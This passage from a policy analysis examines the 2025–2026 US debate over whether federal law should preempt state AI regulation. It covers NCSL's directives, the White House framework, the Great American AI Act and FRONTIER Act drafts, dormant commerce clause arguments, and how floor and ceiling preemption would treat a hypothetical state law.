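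The administration also objected to individual bills. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican, proposed that AI companies publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. The White House called his bill unfixable, and he withdrew it in 2026. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia plans to bring it back.

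### The White House framework and the Colorado case

By early 2026, supporters of preemption were asking for less than a ten-year ban on nearly all state AI laws. On January 28, 2026, a coalition letter from Americans for Prosperity, *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), called for temporary preemption of "certain" state laws while Congress developed a national framework.

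The White House published its own recommendations on March 20, covering seven areas including child protection, copyright and workforce training. According to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*, the White House wanted Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, unduly burdening lawful uses of AI, or penalizing developers when other people misuse their models. States would keep general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children's safety, as well as control over zoning and their own use of AI.

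The Trump administration's framework would have left states considerably more room to regulate AI than the 2025 moratorium, but it would still have threatened the laws that states had written specifically for AI companies. Bloomberg Law's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026) reports that lawmakers in California, New York and Colorado criticized it immediately.

NCSL does not appear to have published a response to the framework. The governors' association summarized it without taking a position. The counties' association was more favorable. Dowdall wrote in *White House sends legislative recommendations on national AI policy framework to Congress* that counties support a national framework if it works with local government and protects residents' rights. The June 2025 coalition had agreed that a moratorium without federal rules was a bad idea, but had not settled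 what its members would accept in exchange for preemption.

Two days before the White House released its recommendations, Blackburn put out a revised draft of her own national AI bill. Dowdall notes that the draft would write many elements of the White House framework into law. The bill's full name includes the phrase "Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos", which is close to the argument Cruz made for the moratorium she defeated.

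The threat of litigation also became real in 2026, when the Justice Department intervened against Colorado's AI law. The law, passed in 2024, requires companies to tell people when they use AI to make consequential decisions about them. It was an obvious target, since the Club for Growth had already named Colorado and California as states likely to "regulate AI to death".

NCSL does not seem to have commented publicly on the case, although its policy against preemption covers it. One possible reason is that defending Colorado in court would mean defending the content of one contested law.

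### The Great American AI Act

In early June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. A year earlier, Trahan had urged the Senate to drop the moratorium. Unlike the moratorium, the draft combined preemption with federal rules.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft bill as the latest of several competing AI frameworks in Congress. The bill would preempt state laws on AI development for three years. It would also put existing federal AI programs into law, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026), and extend a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats through fiscal 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States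 for 3 Years* (2026).

Views of the draft did not divide neatly between supporters and opponents of regulation. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal safety framework yet proposed for the most advanced AI, but judged that the draft as written would do more harm than good because of its preemption clause. A safety group quoted by Roll Call thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

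ARI organized another letter, signed by more than 200 legislators from 42 states. MacKenzie, in *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress*, names its leaders as Michael Moore, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Louis Blessing, an Ohio Republican. The signatories argued that a ban on regulating "development" could reach state laws on copyrighted training data, discrimination and consumer privacy. They also expected companies to use the clause in court against laws that Congress never meant to cover, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026).

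It is uncertain how much state law the clause would displace. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the clause would spare several recent state measures, including New York's rules on AI in advertising and an Illinois bill on transparency for the largest models. The Illinois example is surprising because a transparency rule for large models applies to the companies that develop them. If informed readers can disagree about this case, the legislators had reason to expect lawsuits over which state laws the clause displaces.

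NCSL was not behind this letter either, and it does not appear to have published a response to the draft. The closest it has come is the AI directive that went to its members in July (NCSL, 2026). The directive calls for federal reporting requirements on models that pose significant national security or public safety risks. It also calls for federal risk evaluations before companies release the most advanced systems, for example to check whether they could help someone make a biological weapon. NCSL could therefore support a federal safety law for advanced AI in principle, but it would object to the three-year preemption because the directive calls for savings clauses.

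### After the midterms

Congress did not pass the Great American AI Act before the November elections. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found that lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI development but had no quick path to a law. By late September, the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before the elections dealt with electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’: Congress struggles with policies rippling from AI development* (2026).

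Democrats won both houses and take control in January 2027, which makes a repeat of the 2025 moratorium unlikely because Republicans will no longer decide what goes into a reconciliation bill. A compromise that trades preemption for federal safety rules is still possible, as Trahan's draft shows, though it would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. WLF (2026), a blog from the free-market Washington Legal Foundation, concluded in June that preemption would require bipartisan compromise even with all three branches involved.

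State legislators are still arguing over the terms of preemption. At a Washington conference on December 1, Fiefia criticized a three-year preemption provision in a proposed Frontier AI Act. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said, according to Keith. But he opposed only broad preemption. He suggested that states keep authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud while the federal government handles catastrophic risks that cross state lines. His position is softer than NCSL's, and it may undercut his own Utah bill, since safety protocols at AI companies could easily fall under federal authority.

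## The case for state authority and the case for one national standard

Fiefia would divide AI policy by subject, but NCSL formally opposes any preemption of state AI laws. It argues that states are good places to experiment, that they act faster than Congress, that somebody has to act while no federal law exists, and that uniform rules should come from states and Congress working together.

### States as laboratories

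In a 2025 directive on AI in financial services, NCSL called states "laboratories of democracy". The idea comes from Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932), a case in which the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that required a license to make and sell ice. Brandeis wrote that a single state could serve as a laboratory and try new social and economic experiments "without risk to the rest of the country".

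States can learn from another state's AI law if the law changes something there and not elsewhere, someone measures the result, and other states can still act on it. A law on AI in hiring could meet these conditions, since researchers could compare employers in neighboring states. A law on how companies build their models mostly could not, because developers usually sell the same model everywhere. Texans get whatever safety a California law produces, so researchers have no unaffected state to compare with California.

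Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, object instead that states could keep experimenting under a moratorium, as long as their laws treated AI like any other technology. They think experiments aimed at AI developers cost too much, and they cite a New York bill and an Illinois bill, each with its own reporting rules and audits. But a state can't learn whether AI companies should publish safety plans by passing a law that doesn't single out AI.

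States have already learned this way from California's SB 53. Bullock reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, complies by publishing only a cursory account of its safety practices, because the law sets no minimum quality. The Great American AI Act copies parts of SB 53 almost word for word but would let the Commerce Department set one.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, also describes states as laboratories. It finds that the most ambitious state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. This is good evidence of what legislators will pass, but much weaker evidence of which rules prevent harm.

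### Speed and the missing federal law

Congress has been slow, as NCSL claims. Saxena (2026) reported in mid-September, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. But Congress can move faster on a narrow subject. According to Brookings' *States are legislating AI, but a moratorium could stall their progress* (2025), it passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act in 2025, which gives social media platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images published without consent.

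Acting quickly also produces mistakes. Colorado delayed its 2024 AI law, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one that takes effect in January 2027, according to *Who gets to regulate AI?* (2026), an explainer site from Addicting Info. Some companies probably spent two years preparing for duties that never applied.

NCSL can reply that Colorado fixed its law before it took effect. Bullock worries that Congress would be slower to fix its own. Because federal AI laws are much harder to pass than state ones, he thinks broad preemption could lock in a 2026 framework while the risks grow. The Great American AI Act would address this by ending its preemption after three years, which the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) presents as a way to force Congress to stay engaged. States would still lose three years of legislative sessions, in which Bullock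 expects they would otherwise pass laws that were politically unrealistic in 2026.

Frazier and Thierer deny that the lack of a federal AI law leaves a gap. They point out that laws on consumer protection, civil rights and defective products already apply to AI. They also note that Congress preempted state barriers to telecommunications in 1996 and some internet taxes in 1998 without creating a new regulatory system. However, the Federal Communications Commission already regulated phone companies, which weakens the telecommunications example.

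Their point about existing law is stronger. As Brookings notes, the attorneys general of California and New Jersey have issued guidance on how existing state laws apply to AI. But general laws mostly deal with harm after it happens. They don't require a developer to publish a safety plan or report a near miss.

NCSL's claim that states must fill a gap was a good reason to oppose the 2025 moratorium, which offered no federal rules in exchange. But NCSL has to rely on its other arguments to oppose a federal law that fills the gap.

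### Uniformity by agreement

NCSL accepts that some uniformity is useful. In the 2026 directive, it refers to "shared national goals" and asks Congress to consult states throughout the legislative process. States can also align their laws without Congress. Bullock says the California, New York and Illinois laws have substantially identical transparency rules for frontier models, the most advanced AI systems.

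No state can bind another. Illinois requires audits that California does not, and any legislature can add different requirements next year. Consultation also doesn't settle who decides when states and Congress disagree. NCSL would let each state go further than the federal rules, so only the minimum would be uniform.

Obernolte and Trahan's June draft proposes a different partnership, in which state attorneys general could receive companies' confidential safety reports and enforce the federal rules alongside the US attorney general. Trahan's office compares this to the Clean Air Act. Because Congress would write the single standard that states help enforce, the arrangement is worse for state legislatures, which NCSL represents, than for attorneys general.

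### The case for a single standard

A coalition letter from January 2026 summarizes the case for preemption. The version posted by the R Street Institute, *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026), emphasizes the cost of complying with different state rules. The signatories argue that large companies may be able to absorb this cost but startups can't, so a patchwork of laws protects the biggest firms from competition.

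This argument fits some laws better than others. California's AB 2013 is a good example for the coalition because it requires developers of any size to post summaries of their training data, but SB 53 is a poor one because its main duties apply only to the largest developers.

Estimates of the total cost are uncertain. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), CCIA, a technology trade group, estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that would come from extra tax revenue due to faster AI adoption. The estimate therefore depends mostly on CCIA's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption.

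The coalition also objects that a few states could set standards for the whole country. Someone in Ohio can't vote out a California legislator whose law changes the AI products sold in Ohio. This is a serious objection to state rules on AI development, though Congress can override those rules whenever it has the votes. But the objection also weakens the complaint about a patchwork, because if every company follows California's rules nationwide, each faces one demanding standard instead of 50 conflicting ones.

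In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Obernolte and Trahan argue that a national standard would serve the public as well as companies. They write that the most advanced systems are built in one state and used in all 50, and that "protections that depend on your zip code are not enough". This is probably the best argument for a federal safety law. But a federal minimum that states could exceed would also protect people in every state, so the argument doesn't by itself justify barring states from setting stricter rules.

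The White House goes further. In its March framework, it called AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with national security implications, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. The coalition letter also cites national security but barely explains how state laws threaten it.

Bullock argues that if AI becomes a serious security problem, only the federal government will have the expertise and resources to regulate it, and that it needs to start building them now. He uses Illinois's audit law as an example. AI companies will choose and pay their auditors under vague standards, so auditors may compete to be lenient. A federal agency could license auditors and set rules on conflicts of interest.

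The draft would authorize $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that would run this system. The center's current appropriation is $15 million. But Congress could approve the money and the licensing system without preempting any state law, so Bullock's argument supports federal action more than it supports preemption.

### The commerce clause

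Some opponents of state AI laws say the Constitution already forbids them. Its commerce clause gives Congress power over commerce among the states. *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a memo by the law firm Arnold & Porter for a startup lobby, explains that the clause also bars certain state economic regulations even when Congress hasn't acted. Lawyers call this rule the dormant commerce clause.

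The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz applied the doctrine to state AI laws in September 2025, and similar language appeared in the December 2025 order, according to *President Trump's AI National Policy Executive Order Is an Unambiguous Threat*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. The article quotes an Institute for Law & AI analysis that calls the argument "legally meritless" as applied to the state laws named in a draft of the order.

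The biggest obstacle to the argument is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from cruelly confined pigs, even if farmers raised them in other states. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023) explains that the Court refused to automatically strike down state laws for affecting business elsewhere if they don't discriminate against out-of-state companies. The ruling protects most state AI laws, which apply equally to developers in every state.

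Critics of those laws still see some room to challenge them. R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* argues that AI is more deeply tied to interstate commerce than pork is. Andreessen Horowitz's *The Dormant Commerce Clause Explained* says the ruling was so splintered that it left the law confused. But even the International Center for Law & Economics' *State Laws with Out Of State Economic Impacts* (2025), which criticizes state laws with out-of-state effects, acknowledges that courts have retreated from policing them.

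The constitutional argument against a state AI law may depend largely on whether a company can follow the law in that state alone. *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, argues that the validity of state internet laws should depend partly on whether services can reliably locate their users. A chatbot company that can locate its users could show a required notice only to people in Utah, but it could not cheaply train a separate model for them. The constitutional argument is therefore strongest against state rules on training and weak against rules on notices. It is also fairly weak against SB 53's publication requirement, since a company can publish a document without changing its model.

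The Justice Department made an equal protection argument in the first federal challenge to a state AI law, Colorado's 2024 act. It claimed that requiring companies to prevent unequal outcomes would in effect force them to consider race, sex and religion. If the commerce clause argument against state AI laws is weak, opponents have a reason to lobby Congress instead of relying on lawsuits, because Congress can preempt those laws even if courts would uphold them.

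### Positions in between

Bullock would accept preemption if it covered the same subjects as the new federal rules. He objects to the Great American AI Act because it would displace any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. He thinks that category covers much more than the federal framework would replace.

Trahan's office interprets the draft narrowly. It says the draft would replace the three state frontier laws with federal versions and preempt AB 2013 and part of a California law on watermarking AI content. Under this reading, states would keep general laws, product liability claims and rules on AI products after their release. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) agrees that the three frontier laws could be preempted.

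Bullock expects courts to go further, because they tend to look at what a law does as well as how it is worded. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, for example, the Supreme Court treated a California ban on selling certain meat as a command to slaughterhouses that federal law barred the state from giving. By the same reasoning, the draft could displace an Idaho law on chatbots and children if companies could comply only by changing how they train their models. Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly displace Colorado's new law and parts of a Texas one.

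In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would preempt state rules only on the catastrophic risks that the federal framework covers, and leave states their authority over child safety, privacy and consumer protection. This change won over Public Knowledge, a technology policy group, according to a release from Trahan's office. The bill came close to the trade Bullock had recommended, but it still conflicted with NCSL's position, which makes no exception for preemption paired with equivalent federal rules.

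### What NCSL wants from Congress

In both its 2025 and 2026 directives, NCSL asks Congress to set a "strong baseline" on data privacy, transparency and human oversight and to let states build on it. Both directives also contain the same sentence opposing any attempt to preempt state AI laws.

The 2025 text is otherwise quite general. The 2026 text is closer to an outline for a bill:

- Federal law should contain savings clauses and transition periods so that states can keep enforcing their laws.
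- Regulation should depend on risk, with narrow federal expectations for clearly defined high-risk uses. States would tailor rules for fields such as housing, health care and elections.
- A voluntary system should collect reports of AI failures and unexpected harmful behavior.
- Federal law should require reporting on dangerous models and evaluations of the most advanced systems before release, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms.

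NCSL also asks for federal money and expertise to help states enforce their laws, and for better data on the jobs that AI eliminates or changes. Its 2025 text supported "robust" federal investment in workforce training. One committee draft of the 2026 text, as NCSL printed it, has "responsible" instead. Another has "responsible robust", probably because "robust" was left in by mistake during editing.

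The new material makes NCSL's position more practical and in places more favorable to industry. NCSL now asks Congress to avoid "unnecessary regulatory burdens" and to minimize the cost of reporting. Its voluntary incident system is weaker than SB 53, which requires large developers to report serious safety incidents. The separate reporting duty for dangerous models could partly make up for this.

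NCSL's request for savings clauses fits awkwardly with its opposition to all preemption, because a savings clause is most useful in a law that preempts something. NCSL may want the clauses as a precaution, since courts sometimes find that a federal law displaces state law even when Congress didn't say so. It may also want them as a fallback in case Congress preempts state laws anyway.

NCSL's internet directive, also on the 2025 agenda, is more flexible. In it, NCSL opposes only "blanket" preemption of state privacy and security laws and concedes that "there may be a need for uniformity" because data crosses state lines. AI services also reach people over the internet, so the same reasoning should apply to at least some AI rules.

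NCSL could reply that a federal floor would provide the uniformity it had in mind. But the directive endorses a floor first and then introduces the concession with "However", which suggests that a floor may not always be enough. The two positions are hard to reconcile, and the AI directive would be more consistent if it allowed the same exception.

### One state law under three kinds of federal law

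Suppose Congress requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety plan and report serious incidents within 15 days. One state sets a three-day deadline for reports and requires a yearly outside audit. It also requires chatbots to tell users they are talking to an AI, and its courts hear ordinary product liability claims.

The effect on the state's rules would depend on whether federal law set a floor, set a ceiling that barred states from adding duties for these developers, or set that ceiling with a savings clause for user notices and general laws.

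| State rule | Floor | Ceiling | Ceiling with savings clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report incidents within three days | Stays | Falls | Falls |
| Yearly outside audit | Stays | Falls | Falls |
| Notice to chatbot users | Stays | Falls | Stays |
| Product liability claims | Stays | Uncertain | Stays |

Under the floor, a company would probably report every incident within three days to avoid running two reporting systems. One state would then have set the national practice, as the coalition fears. Under the ceiling, the company would have one deadline, but no state could require audits if the federal safety plans proved worthless. The savings clause would keep the protections that users notice most, but not state audit requirements. Product liability is uncertain under a plain ceiling because a court might treat a damages award as an extra duty.

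The FRONTIER Act has moved from one of these models toward another. Section 9 of the July version barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in the areas the bill covers, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). That version set a ceiling on a few subjects and preserved state authority elsewhere.

On November 19, Trahan released an outline that would replace it with "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the bill would survive. Broadband Breakfast reported ten days later that the full text was still unavailable. The new version would be much closer to what NCSL wants, but it would need a way to decide which state laws are more protective. A state law might be stricter in one way and looser in another, for example if it set a three-day deadline but defined "incident" more narrowly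 than Congress does.
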